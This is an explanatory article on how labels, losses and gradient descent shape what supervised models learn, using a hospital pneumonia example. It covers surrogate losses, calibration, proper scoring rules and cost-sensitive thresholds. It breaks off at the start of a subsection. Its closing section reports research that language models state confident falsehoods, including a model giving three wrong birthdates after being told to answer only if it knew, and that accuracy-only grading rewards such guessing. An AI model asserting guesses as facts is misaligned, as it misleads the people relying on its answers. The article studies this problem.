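# Supervised learning from labelled data: how examples and error measures set the training signal

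## How a system learns from labelled examples

Supervised learning builds a computer system from examples instead of hand-written rules. People collect inputs, label each one with the output they consider right, and run a procedure that adjusts the system until its outputs are close to those labels. Stanford HAI's *What is Supervised Learning?* lists image classification, spam detection and speech recognition among the common uses of supervised learning. Large language models such as ChatGPT are trained in much the same way.

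Suppose a hospital wants software that flags pneumonia on chest scans. Staff gather 1,000 scans, 50 of which show pneumonia, and a radiologist marks each one yes or no. Each scan is an input, and the yes or no is its label, the output attached to a training input as the right answer. *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a machine learning textbook (Hardt and Recht, 2021), explains that the word "supervised" refers only to the availability of these labels.

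The software is a model, a mathematical function that takes an input and returns an output. It contains adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, and training consists of changing them. For a given scan, the model returns a probability for each possible label, such as 0.3 for yes and 0.7 for no, and these probabilities add up to 1. A model "prefers" one answer to another when it gives that answer a higher probability or score. The word is not meant to imply that the model has desires.

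Training also needs a measure of how far off the model is. In practice, the procedure reduces the loss, a number it computes from the model's output and the label. The loss is usually a surrogate, a smooth stand-in for the error rate, which is the share of examples on which the model's answer differs from the label.

### One training step

A very crude model might reduce each scan to a single number, the cloudiness of the lungs. It multiplies the cloudiness by one parameter, the weight, and adds a second, the constant, to get a score. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability of pneumonia. Both parameters start at 0, so every scan initially gets a score of 0 and a probability of 0.5.

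The procedure picks a scan at random. On average, one pick in twenty is a pneumonia scan, and this pick is one of them, with a cloudiness of 2 and the label "yes". The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.5, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69.

Next the procedure works out, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. This rate is the parameter's slope, and the slopes together form the gradient. For this loss, the slope is the probability of yes minus the label (1 for yes, 0 for no), times whatever the parameter multiplies. The weight's slope is (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −1, and the constant's is (0.5 − 1) × 1 = −0.5. Both are negative, so raising either parameter slightly lowers the loss. The procedure moves each parameter against its slope, in this case by a tenth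 of the slope, which makes the weight 0.1 and the constant 0.05. The same scan now scores 0.25, which raises its probability of pneumonia to 0.56 and lowers its loss to 0.58.

That was one step of gradient descent. It also changed the output for every other scan, not always in the right direction. For a clear lung with a cloudiness of 0.5 and the label no, the output rose from 0.50 to 0.525. Hardt and Recht point out that in the earliest learning rule of this kind, too, correcting one example can introduce errors on others. If the procedure picks the clear lung next, it lowers both parameters, to about 0.074 and −0.0025. The output is then 0.536 for the cloudy scan and 0.509 for the clear one.

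The gap is tiny, but it came from two labels and a loss, without anyone writing a rule that connects cloudiness with pneumonia. The adjustments that follow from the labels and loss are the training signal. A real system learns in the same way, with millions or billions of parameters and many steps.

### From the training set to new scans

The hospital already has answers for its 1,000 scans, but it wants good answers for next year's patients, and nobody can compute the average loss on scans that do not exist yet. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik set out the usual way around this problem, called empirical risk minimisation. "Risk" is the average loss over all the cases the system could be given, and "empirical risk" is the average loss over the examples in hand. The procedure picks the function with the lowest empirical risk, on the assumption that it will also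 be close to the best function for the other cases.

Vapnik's account of learning has three components: a source of inputs, a supervisor who returns an output for each input, and a machine that can choose from a set of functions. Learning means choosing the function that best approximates the supervisor's responses, whether or not those responses are correct. If the supervisor is a radiologist who always misreads a certain kind of scan, software that reproduces the misreading has succeeded by this definition.

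To check the assumption, the hospital keeps another 200 labelled scans, say, out of training. These form the test set, and the original 1,000 form the training set. Suppose the trained model gets 20 of the 1,000 training scans wrong and 12 of the 200 test scans. Its error rate is 2% on the training set and 6% on the test set, and the test figure estimates its error rate on new data. Hardt and Recht call the difference, here four percentage points, the generalisation gap. A small gap doesn't by itself show that a model is useful, since a model that gives the same answer to every input has almost no gap and is nearly always useless.

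A large gap usually means that the model has fitted peculiarities of its training examples, or overfitted. Vapnik warns that when there are few examples relative to the range of functions the model can represent, even zero training errors do not guarantee a low error rate afterwards. He reports that a neural network trained on 9,709 digits from US postal codes misread 5.1% of 2,007 test digits, while people misread about 2.5%. Later changes to the method reduced the machine error rate to 3.3%.

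All of this assumes that the training set and the test set come from the same source as the inputs the system will receive in use. The standard form of the assumption is that each example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. This is hard to achieve even in simple cases. In a random sample of American voters, an example Hardt and Recht mention, some people will be out of reach or decline to answer, and populations also change over time. If the hospital buys a new scanner, or lends the software to a children's ward, the 6% is no longer a reliable guide to the system's performance. Such a difference between training inputs and inputs in use is called a distribution shift, and Hardt and Recht judge current models "surprisingly fragile" to such shifts, including small natural ones.

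### How the learning rules developed

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised the perceptron, an image classifier with 400 light sensors, in 1957. It sorted 20-by-20-pixel pictures into two classes by adding up weighted inputs and checking whether the sum was positive. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) held that such a system keeps no copy of what it has seen, and that anything it retains takes the form of "a preference for a particular response". His learning rule, published in 1960, changes the weights only after a mistake, by adding the input to them or subtracting it, depending on the direction of the error.

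A few months later Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published a rule that corrects the weights in proportion to the error. *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (Widrow and Hoff, 1960) describes their machine as about as big as a lunch pail. An operator set a pattern on a grid of 16 toggle switches, set one more switch to the desired output, read the error off a meter, and adjusted 17 weights by hand until the error was zero.

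The two rules look similar but can behave differently when the decision is right. Suppose the label is +1 and the weighted sum is 0.2. The sum is positive, so the decision is right and the perceptron rule changes nothing, but the Widrow-Hoff rule computes an error of 0.8 and raises the sum. If the sum is 3, the perceptron rule again changes nothing, while the Widrow-Hoff rule lowers the sum towards 1, even though the sum was well above zero and the decision was right.

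Widrow and Lehr (1990) explain in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* that the perceptron rule will find weights that get every training example right if such weights exist, but the Widrow-Hoff rule may not. If none exist, the perceptron rule never stops changing the weights and often misses a low-error solution, while the Widrow-Hoff rule still arrives at reasonable weights. The same machine, trained on the same labelled examples, can therefore give different answers depending on how its designers measured error.

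Both rules train a single layer of weights. Networks with intermediate layers are harder to train because the labels specify only the final output, not what the intermediate units should compute. Backpropagation solves this by working backwards from the output error to calculate how much each weight in each layer contributed to it. Paul Werbos developed the method in 1971 to little notice, and *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made it widely known. In one of the paper's experiments, a network trained on 100 of the 104 facts about who was related to whom in two family trees completed the other four correctly.

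Very deep networks still gave disappointing results for another two decades. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* attributes this to a lack of labelled data and computing power. Both were available by 2012. Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site had labelled ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million web images, and a University of Toronto team trained a network on 1.2 million of them, sorted into 1,000 classes. In that year's ImageNet competition, the correct label was missing from the network's five most probable answers on 15.3% of test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

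### Language models and rewards

A language model takes text as input and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To answer a question, it produces one token, adds it to the text, and predicts again from the longer text, as *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes.

A language model's first and largest stage of training is pretraining, on vast collections of unannotated text. The label is the next word in the text, so after "The quick brown fox" it is "jumps", and after "The quick brown fox jumps" it is "over". *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) treats language modelling as a long series of classification problems, with the whole vocabulary as the set of classes. This is called self-supervised learning because, as Xiao and Zhu (2025) put it in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, the supervision comes from the data itself and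 not from human annotators. The training signal works much as it does with human-labelled data, since there is still an input, a label and a loss.

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), that dataset consists of demonstrations, which are complete example answers for the model to reproduce. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) stresses that the model still learns to predict the next token and only the training text changes.

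Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system without giving it the right answer. The system produces an output, receives a score called a reward, and is adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The missing answer hardly matters for a yes-or-no question, because a low score for "no" implies "yes". But if the system writes a full report on a chest scan and gets 0.3 out of 1, the score doesn't show what a better report would have contained. The idea is nearly as old as the perceptron. Widrow and Lehr recall a "punish/reward" algorithm from the mid-1960s, meant for problems where uncertainty about the error made supervised training impractical. For language models, the score often comes from a reward model, a second model trained on human comparisons of outputs. Efforts to improve AI systems increasingly go into training after pretraining, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report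 2026*, a news summary of the international scientific report of that name.

### From intended goal to learned behaviour

In their 1960 report, Widrow and Hoff wrote that an adaptive system organises itself to comply, as well as possible, with "the wishes of the designer". In their machine, the designer could convey those wishes only through the position of one switch. Later systems use far more labels, but people still convey their wishes in the same kind of way. The people who train a system have an intended goal for what it should do, including on inputs no one has labelled, and they express part of that goal in labels. The loss combines the labels and the model's outputs into a number, and training reduces that number to produce the learned behaviour. Any one of these four parts (intended goal, labels, loss, learned behaviour) can fail even when the others do not.

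The hospital may never have decided whether a faint shadow that will clear up without treatment counts as pneumonia, in which case no set of labels can match its goal. If it has decided, the labels may still be wrong because the radiologist misread some scans or a clerk copied the answers from billing records. Even if the goal is clear and every label is right, the loss may penalize a false alarm as heavily as a missed pneumonia, which few doctors would accept.

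Even with a sensible loss function, a model can reach a low loss through a shortcut, such as relying on a mark that one ward's scanner leaves on the images of the sickest patients. Labels often constrain the model too little to prevent this. According to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a label that picks out one of 1,000 classes imposes about 10 bits of constraint on the model. Labels for 1.2 million images therefore impose about 12 million bits, while the network has 60 million parameters. Many different settings of those parameters fit the same labels but may give different predictions for a new image.

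## How an error measure becomes a training signal, and what it makes the system prefer

The hospital judges its software by the error rate, but gradient descent cannot use the error rate for training. Suppose the model gives a pneumonia scan a probability of 0.45 for "yes". With the usual cut-off of 0.5, it answers "no", which is one mistake. If a small adjustment raises the probability to 0.49, the model has improved, but it still answers "no" and the count of mistakes stays the same. The count changes only when a probability crosses 0.5. Everywhere else its slope is zero, so gradient descent has no direction to move in. The hospital's training step instead uses minus the logarithm of the label's probability as its loss, which falls from 0.80 to 0.71 over the same adjustment.

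Minimizing the number of mistakes by some other method is rarely practical. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) points out that this is computationally intractable for many kinds of model. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) notes that the general problem is NP-hard even for rules that separate two classes with a straight line or a flat plane, which in practice means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Training therefore relies on a surrogate loss.

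### Three surrogate losses

The formulas are simpler with the labels written as +1 (pneumonia) and −1 (no pneumonia). The model's score is positive for "yes" and negative for "no". Multiplying the score by the label gives the margin, which is positive when the answer is right and large when the model is both right and confident.

Cross-entropy, also known as log loss or logistic loss, is minus the logarithm of the label's probability. In terms of the margin, it is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). Hinge loss is 1 − margin, or zero once the margin passes 1. Squared loss is (1 − margin)², which equals the squared distance between the score and the label.

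| Margin | Mistakes | Cross-entropy | Hinge loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 2.13 | 3 | 9 |
| −0.2 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 4 |

The row for −0.2 is the pneumonia scan with a probability of 0.45. All three losses fall steadily as the margin rises from −2 to 1, even where the number of mistakes stays the same. Above a margin of 1, hinge loss is flat, so a scan with a margin of 3 has no further influence on training. Cross-entropy keeps falling, but more and more slowly, so training continues to raise the scores of scans the model already gets right. Squared loss rises again, which is why the Widrow-Hoff rule, a form of gradient descent on squared loss, lowered a sum of 3 towards 1.

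### The cross-entropy gradient

With the labels written as 1 and 0 again, let p be the probability of "yes", y the label and s the score. The loss is −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p), where one of the two terms is always zero. The loss's slope with respect to p is −y/p + (1 − y)/(1 − p), which simplifies to (p − y)/(p(1 − p)). Since p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), its slope with respect to s is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two slopes gives the loss's slope with respect to s, which is p − y, as in the hospital's first training step.

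Suppose the scan with a probability of 0.45 has a cloudiness of 2, the weight is 0.3 and the constant is −0.8. The slope of the error with respect to the score is 0.45 − 1 = −0.55. A step of 0.06 times each parameter's slope raises the weight to 0.366 and the constant to −0.767, which brings the probability to 0.49. This covers most of the distance to the cut-off but doesn't change the error rate. A second step brings the probability to 0.53, which changes the answer to "yes".

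The cancellation is useful because it keeps the correction large when the model is confidently wrong. If the hospital trained on the squared difference between the probability and the label, the slope would be 2(p − y)p(1 − p). For a pneumonia scan with a probability of 0.01, that is about −0.02, which would produce almost no correction, while the cross-entropy slope is −0.99.

The formula also holds for more than two classes. If three possible answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the second is the label, the slopes of the error with respect to their scores are 0.5, −0.7 and 0.2. Training raises the second score and lowers the other two, and it lowers the first more than the third because the first answer is more probable. Training a language model adjusts the score of every token in its vocabulary in the same way.

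### When a lower loss means fewer mistakes

A model has to give the same score to scans that look identical to it. If 70% of the scans in such a group show pneumonia, the model makes the fewest mistakes by giving them a positive score. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe worked out which losses lead to the same choice. They call a loss classification-calibrated if, for every proportion other than 50%, the best score with the wrong sign (or a score of zero) has a higher average loss than the best score overall. For this group, hinge loss averages 0.6 at a score of 1 and at least 1 at any score of zero or below. Cross-entropy averages 0.61 at a score of 0.85, compared with 0.69 at zero.

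Bartlett and colleagues showed that a convex loss, whose curve never bends downwards, is classification-calibrated exactly when the curve has a single, negative slope at a margin of zero. A group that is 70% positive shows why this is enough. At a score of zero, the slope of the group's average loss is (0.7 − 0.3) times the slope of the loss curve. If the curve's slope is negative, raising the score above zero lowers the average loss, and convexity ensures that the minimum lies on the positive side. Cross-entropy, hinge loss and squared loss all meet this condition.

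A loss can fail even if it is convex and always falls as the margin grows. The same paper gives the example of a loss equal to e^(−2 × margin) for negative margins and e^(−margin) for positive ones, which has a kink at zero. In a group with 60% pneumonia, raising the score above zero lowers the loss by 0.6 × 1 per unit of score on the pneumonia scans but raises it by 0.4 × 2 on the others, so the best score is zero. The best score is also zero for a group with 40% pneumonia. Every group with between one third and two thirds pneumonia gets this same score, so the model cannot separate the mostly ill groups from the mostly healthy ones in that range.

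Passing the test guarantees the right answer only at the minimum of the loss, which training rarely reaches. Bartlett and colleagues therefore also bounded the excess error rate (the amount above the lowest achievable) by the excess loss. For hinge loss, the excess error rate is at most the excess loss. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) proves that for cross-entropy it is at most the square root of twice the excess loss, provided the model can reach the best possible score on every input. An excess loss of 0.01 guarantees an error rate within 1 percentage point of the best for hinge loss, but only within 14 points for cross-entropy. These are worst-case bounds, and Bartlett and colleagues proved tighter ones for when few inputs have labels that split near 50–50.

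Hinge loss has the better guarantee, but its corner at a margin of 1 slows gradient methods. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, constructed losses that are straight lines between margins of −1 and 1 and curve smoothly outside that range, so they have no corner. They proved that these losses have the same kind of guarantee as hinge loss. In a test on small photographs with deliberately corrupted labels, one of these losses outperformed cross-entropy by 2.6%.

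### When a lower loss does not mean fewer mistakes

The original theory of classification calibration assumes that the model can give every distinguishable input its own best score. Most models can't. Ben-David and his co-authors describe a case with only four positions on a line in which this limitation is disastrous. With numbers filled in, it might look like this:

- 450 examples at +0.01 with the label "yes", and 450 at −0.01 with the label "no"
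- 50 examples at −1 with the label "yes", and 50 at +1 with the label "no"

The model multiplies the position by one weight to get the score. Any positive weight gets the 900 examples near the middle right and the 100 outlying ones wrong, for an error rate of 10%. A negative weight does the reverse, for an error rate of 90%. Yet average cross-entropy is lowest, at 0.64, with a weight of about −3. It is 0.75 at a weight of +1, and no positive weight brings it below 0.69. The outlying examples are a hundred times further from zero, so a mistake on one of them produces a much larger loss than a mistake on a central example, whose score is close to zero whatever the weight. Ben-David and colleagues prove that every convex loss has cases like this one, where minimising the loss gives an error rate arbitrarily close to 100% even though another linear rule makes very few mistakes.

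The worst case is less severe when some rule classifies most examples correctly by a clear margin. If a linear rule classifies 99% of the examples correctly by a margin of at least a tenth of the largest possible distance from the centre, the paper's bound for hinge loss limits the error rate to 11%. No convex loss can improve on that worst case by more than a factor of two.

Later theory takes the limits of the model into account. The bounds of Mao and colleagues include a "minimizability gap", the difference between the lowest average loss that one model of the chosen kind can reach and the average it would reach if it could choose the best score for each input separately. In the four-position example this gap is 0.64, and the bound then gives no useful guarantee because it allows an error rate of up to 98%. Claims that a bound fits a particular kind of model also call for caution. *Fundamental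 Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) observes that a recent bound of this type for cross-entropy does not depend on the kind of model.

When data is scarce, a model's test loss can rise while its error rate stays the same, even if the model is very flexible. The hospital's software is wrong on 2% of its training scans and 6% of its test scans. Suppose, for simplicity, that it gives the same probability to every answer it chooses, and that training raises this probability from 0.94 to 0.98 without changing any answers. The average training loss falls from 0.117 to 0.098, because the software is right on 98% of the training scans. It is right on only 94% of the test scans, so the average loss there rises from 0.227 to 0.254, while the error rate stays at 6%.

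If the model classifies every training scan correctly, the training loss doesn't penalize this confidence. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) explains that cross-entropy stays above zero even when the training error rate is zero, so training can keep reducing it by pushing the probabilities closer to 1. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues observed the effect in a 110-layer network that sorted images into 100 classes. Late in training, its cross-entropy on test images got worse while its test error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Stopping at the lowest test loss would have given better probabilities but more classification errors.

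### What each measure favours when the outcome is uncertain

So far the labels have been yes or no, but the effect of an error measure is easier to see when the label is a number. Suppose five past patients who looked identical on admission stayed in hospital for 1, 1, 3, 5 and 20 days, and a model has to predict a single length of stay for all such patients.

| Prediction | Sum of squared errors | Sum of absolute errors | Predictions not exactly right |
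|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day (most common) | 381 | 25 | 3 |
| 3 days (median) | 301 | 23 | 4 |
| 6 days (mean) | 256 | 28 | 5 |

Squared error is lowest at the mean, because its slope is zero only where the deviations above and below the prediction add up to the same amount. Absolute error is lowest at the median, because raising the prediction slightly adds to the error for every patient below it and subtracts the same amount for every patient above it, so only the number of patients on each side matters. Counting exact hits favours the most common value.

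A manager deciding how many beds to prepare needs the mean, because it gives the right total. The median might be more useful to a patient who asks how long people like them usually stay. The labels are the same in both cases, but a model trained with the wrong measure for the purpose will be off by a factor of two, however much data it has.

Forecasters have studied this under the name of elicitation. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) shows that squared error is one of a family of measures, the Bregman functions, that lead to the mean. It also shows that some quantities have no such measure. One example, popular in finance, is conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. No way of scoring single predictions against outcomes has its best expected score at exactly that number. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber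 loss* (2021) works out which scoring functions lead to certain compromises between the mean and the median. These compromises are based on the Huber loss, which is squared for small errors and absolute for large ones.

When labels are 0 or 1, the choice of error measure determines whether a model's output can serve as a probability. Take a group of identical-looking scans, 30% of which show pneumonia. Squared error is lowest at the mean of the labels, 0.3, which is the true probability, and cross-entropy is lowest there too. Absolute error is lowest at the median, 0, so it leads to the same output as for a group in which nobody is ill. Hinge loss has a similar effect, since its best score is −1 whether 30% or 1% of the scans show pneumonia.

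An error measure can have a good guarantee for the error rate and still produce useless probabilities. For small excess losses, the bounds of Mao and colleagues are more favourable for absolute error than for cross-entropy, but of the two, only training with cross-entropy gives a doctor an estimate of the risk, such as 30%.

### Calibration and proper scoring rules

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Among scans that it gives a 30% chance of pneumonia, about 30% should show pneumonia. (Classification calibration is a different property.) To measure a model's calibration, Guo, Pleiss and their co-authors sort predictions into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and average the differences, giving more weight to bins that hold more predictions.

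Calibration on its own is a weak requirement. Since 5% of the hospital's scans show pneumonia, a model that returns 0.05 for every scan is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the staff distinguish patients who have pneumonia from those who don't.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the true probability, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) explain in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that such rules encourage forecasters to be careful and honest. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) dates a general description of them to 1956 and says they became an established way to assess forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology in the 1970s.

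The best-known examples are the log score, which is cross-entropy under another name, and the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome. The proof for the Brier score is short. If the true probability is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report. The first is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the honest report has the lowest expected penalty. For the log score, the expected penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative below p and positive above it, so the minimum is again at q = p.

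The log score penalises overconfidence more heavily than the Brier score. If the true probability is 0.3, reporting 0.01 instead of 0.3 raises the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.29 and the expected log score from 0.61 to 1.39. As the report approaches zero, the expected Brier score levels off at 0.30, while the expected log score grows without limit. In *this-that-model-1.0*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained a small model for automated yes-or-no and multiple-choice decisions on a mixture of the two scores.

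Training on a proper scoring rule does not guarantee a calibrated model, even with logistic regression, the simple model in the hospital example. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. Half the examples are labelled "no" and spread evenly between positions −3 and 1 on a line, and the other half are labelled "yes" and spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of "yes" is therefore 0.5 between −1 and 1, and the label is certain outside that range. Logistic regression can only produce a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest loss gives a probability of about 0.79 at position 0.9, where the true probability is 0.5. A model that always returned 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher cross-entropy.

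The same paper shows that, for a strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping of its outputs would lower its expected loss. Suppose that only 60% of the scans to which a model gives 0.8 show pneumonia. Replacing every 0.8 with 0.6 would lower the expected loss, by the definition of a strictly proper loss. Logistic regression cannot make this correction, but a large network could make it with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this is why well-trained networks are often calibrated without special treatment.

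Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the accurate image classifiers of the day were badly overconfident, unlike smaller networks a decade earlier. They also found that a simple remedy, temperature scaling, worked well. It divides all the model's scores by one number chosen on held-out examples. In the hospital's case, dividing by about 1.41 turns a confidence of 0.98 back into 0.94 without changing any answer. In 2021, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues reported in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the newest image models were among the best calibrated. Model size and the amount of pretraining did not fully explain the improvement, and they concluded that the network's design matters a great deal. Błasiok and colleagues point to the data instead. The networks of 2017 fitted small training sets perfectly, so a low training loss was a poor guide to the loss on new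 images, whereas later models train on so much data that the two losses nearly coincide. The two explanations are compatible, but the second is a heuristic argument, not an experiment.

### When some mistakes cost more than others

Even with a perfectly calibrated model, the hospital still has to choose the probability at which the software flags a scan. A cut-off of 0.5 gives the fewest mistakes, but using it means treating a missed pneumonia and a false alarm as equally bad.

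Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the alternative, which is to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost. If the probability of pneumonia is p, flagging the scan has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm), and not flagging it has an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss). Flagging is the better choice when the first is no larger than the second, which happens when

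p ≥ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If the penalty is 19 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, a scan should go to a doctor when the probability that it is not clear exceeds 1/20, or 0.05. A scan that is 90% likely to be clear should therefore still go to a doctor. The same calculation applies to tests that deduct marks from language models for wrong answers.

Error rate and weighted penalty can rank models in opposite order. Of the hospital's 1,000 scans, 50 show pneumonia, and each miss counts as much as 19 false alarms. A model that never flags anything has an error rate of only 5%, but its 50 misses give it a penalty of 50 × 19 = 950. A model with 5 misses and 200 false alarms has an error rate of 20.5% but a penalty of 5 × 19 + 200 = 295. Flagging every scan also gives a penalty of 950, so neither trivial policy is useful here.

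Many practitioners try to build the costs into training instead, by giving the rarer or more serious class more weight or by removing examples of the common class. Elkan shows that multiplying the number of negative examples by t/(1 − t) makes the usual cut-off of 0.5 equivalent to a threshold of t on the original data. For a threshold of 0.05 the factor is 1/19, which cuts the 950 clear scans to 50 and makes the two classes equal in size.

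Balancing the training set means that the model's outputs are no longer true probabilities. A model trained on the balanced set returns 0.5 for a scan whose real chance of pneumonia is 5%. Elkan shows how to convert the outputs back, provided that the scans within each class look the same as before. Here, the conversion divides the odds by 19. An output of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, which become 4 to 19, or a probability of about 0.17.

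Elkan's own advice is to train on the data as they are and then move the threshold. This keeps the probabilities meaningful and lets the hospital revise its costs later without retraining. But the advice depends on good probabilities. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* shows that, given enough data, moving the threshold is the best solution if the model can represent the true probabilities. If it can't, the best parameters change with the costs, and the paper recommends weighting the loss during training. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) adds some theoretical support for weighted losses, with what it describes as the first guarantee for a cost-sensitive surrogate that takes the model's limits into account.

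Another common response to rare classes is to replace the error rate with the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates within each class. Software that never flags anything then scores 50%, and the model with 5 misses and 200 false alarms scores about 15.5%. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) proposes two families of surrogate losses for this kind of problem. But balancing is also a choice about how much each kind of error should count. With 19 clear scans for every pneumonia scan, a miss counts 19 times as much as a false alarm. If pneumonia became half as common, that ratio would rise to about 39, although a miss would do no more harm to the patient.

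### Costs that vary from case to case

Costs can also differ between two examples of the same class. Elkan gives the example of a bank that decides whether to approve credit card payments. Refusing a legitimate customer costs $20 in annoyance, refusing a fraudster is worth $20, approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of it, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. With these figures, the threshold for refusing a payment depends on its size. The bank should refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is above 23%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%.

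A bank can use its accounts to work out how much its mistakes cost, but tasks like moderating online comments have no such records. For these tasks, Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, derived a cost for each example from how far the human annotators agreed, assuming that a mistake on a clear-cut case is worse than one on a borderline case. Under their formula, a mistake on a comment that all ten annotators called toxic counts about seven times as much as one on a comment that split them six to four. They then divided the total cost of a model's mistakes by the cost of getting every example wrong.

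Two models with the same error rate could differ a good deal in how serious their mistakes are. A simple model had an error rate of 5.3% on 1.8 million comments but a cost-weighted error of only 1.8%, because most of its mistakes were on comments that people disagreed about. For images of injured turkeys, the figures were 6.7% and 4.2%. For predicting high blood pressure, where the cost was the distance from the diagnostic threshold, they were 21.7% and 14.8%.

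Training on these costs mostly did not improve the cost-weighted error. Weighting each example's loss by its cost reduced the cost-weighted error by 14.5% on the turkey images, increased it by 6.6% on a set of plant photographs, and made little difference on the other two datasets. Resampling the data and shifting the threshold were no more reliable. Focal loss, which reduces the weight of examples that the model already classifies confidently, was far worse. At stronger settings, the models put almost everything in one class, and the cost-weighted error rose to between 82% and 97% on the real datasets. Kang and Mussmann say this happened because the confidently classified examples were mostly the clear-cut, high-cost ones.

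They suspect that weighting helps only when a model can predict the cost of a mistake from the input. On an artificial dataset built to have this property, weighting cut the cost-weighted error from 0.50% to 0.40%, and training the model to predict the signed cost directly cut it to 0.26%. They also mention earlier work which found that the effect of weighting fades during training in large networks that can fit all their training examples. A network that gets every training example right has little left to trade off between low-cost and high-cost mistakes.

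## Why grading by accuracy teaches language models to guess

The hospital could weight its mistakes, counting a missed pneumonia as equal to 19 false alarms. Most tests of language models have no such weighting. They give a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a confident falsehood scores the same as "I don't know". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that this helps explain why language models still hallucinate (state plausible falsehoods with confidence). In an earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), they reported asking the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

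### From writing answers to judging them

Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would produce errors even if every sentence in the training text were true, so falsehoods in that text, which people often blame for hallucinations, are not the only possible cause.

The proof starts from an easier task, deciding whether a given text is valid. This is yes-or-no classification, like sorting scans, and any language model can do it by accepting a text if it gives that text a high enough probability and rejecting it otherwise. A model that writes only valid text must give errors little or no probability, which would also make it a good classifier. So a model that is a poor classifier must also write errors.

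To make this exact, divide all plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and write |V| and |E| for the number of each. The classifier's test takes half its examples from the source of the training text, which contains no errors, and half at random from E. The cut-off for accepting a text is a probability of 1/|E|. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
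- err_iiv is the classifier's error rate on the half-and-half test (the letters stand for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts per error, which is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes the texts it accepts and how often those texts occur in the source.

Suppose the texts are the 365 possible claims about one person's birthday, and the model has seen nothing about this person. The best it can do is give each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the true one. It classifies every error correctly and every valid example incorrectly, which makes err_iiv 0.5. There is one valid text for 364 errors, and δ is zero because the classifier accepts nothing. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0, or about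 99.7%, which is also how often a date picked at random is wrong.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing the test with what the model writes. An error that the classifier wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the test. Valid texts that the classifier wrongly rejects make up half as much of the test as of the source. The model writes rejected texts as often as they occur in the source, to within the difference δ. Each valid rejected text has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of what the model writes, and the other rejected texts it writes must be errors.

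A model could avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know", which counts as valid. But if the source always gives the date, this model puts all its probability on a text the source never produces, so δ equals 1 and the bound drops below zero. Training on cross-entropy discourages this. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the size of the loss's slope with respect to a factor that scales the probabilities of all accepted texts together. While δ is above zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, and gradient descent tends to find it.

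### Facts that appear once

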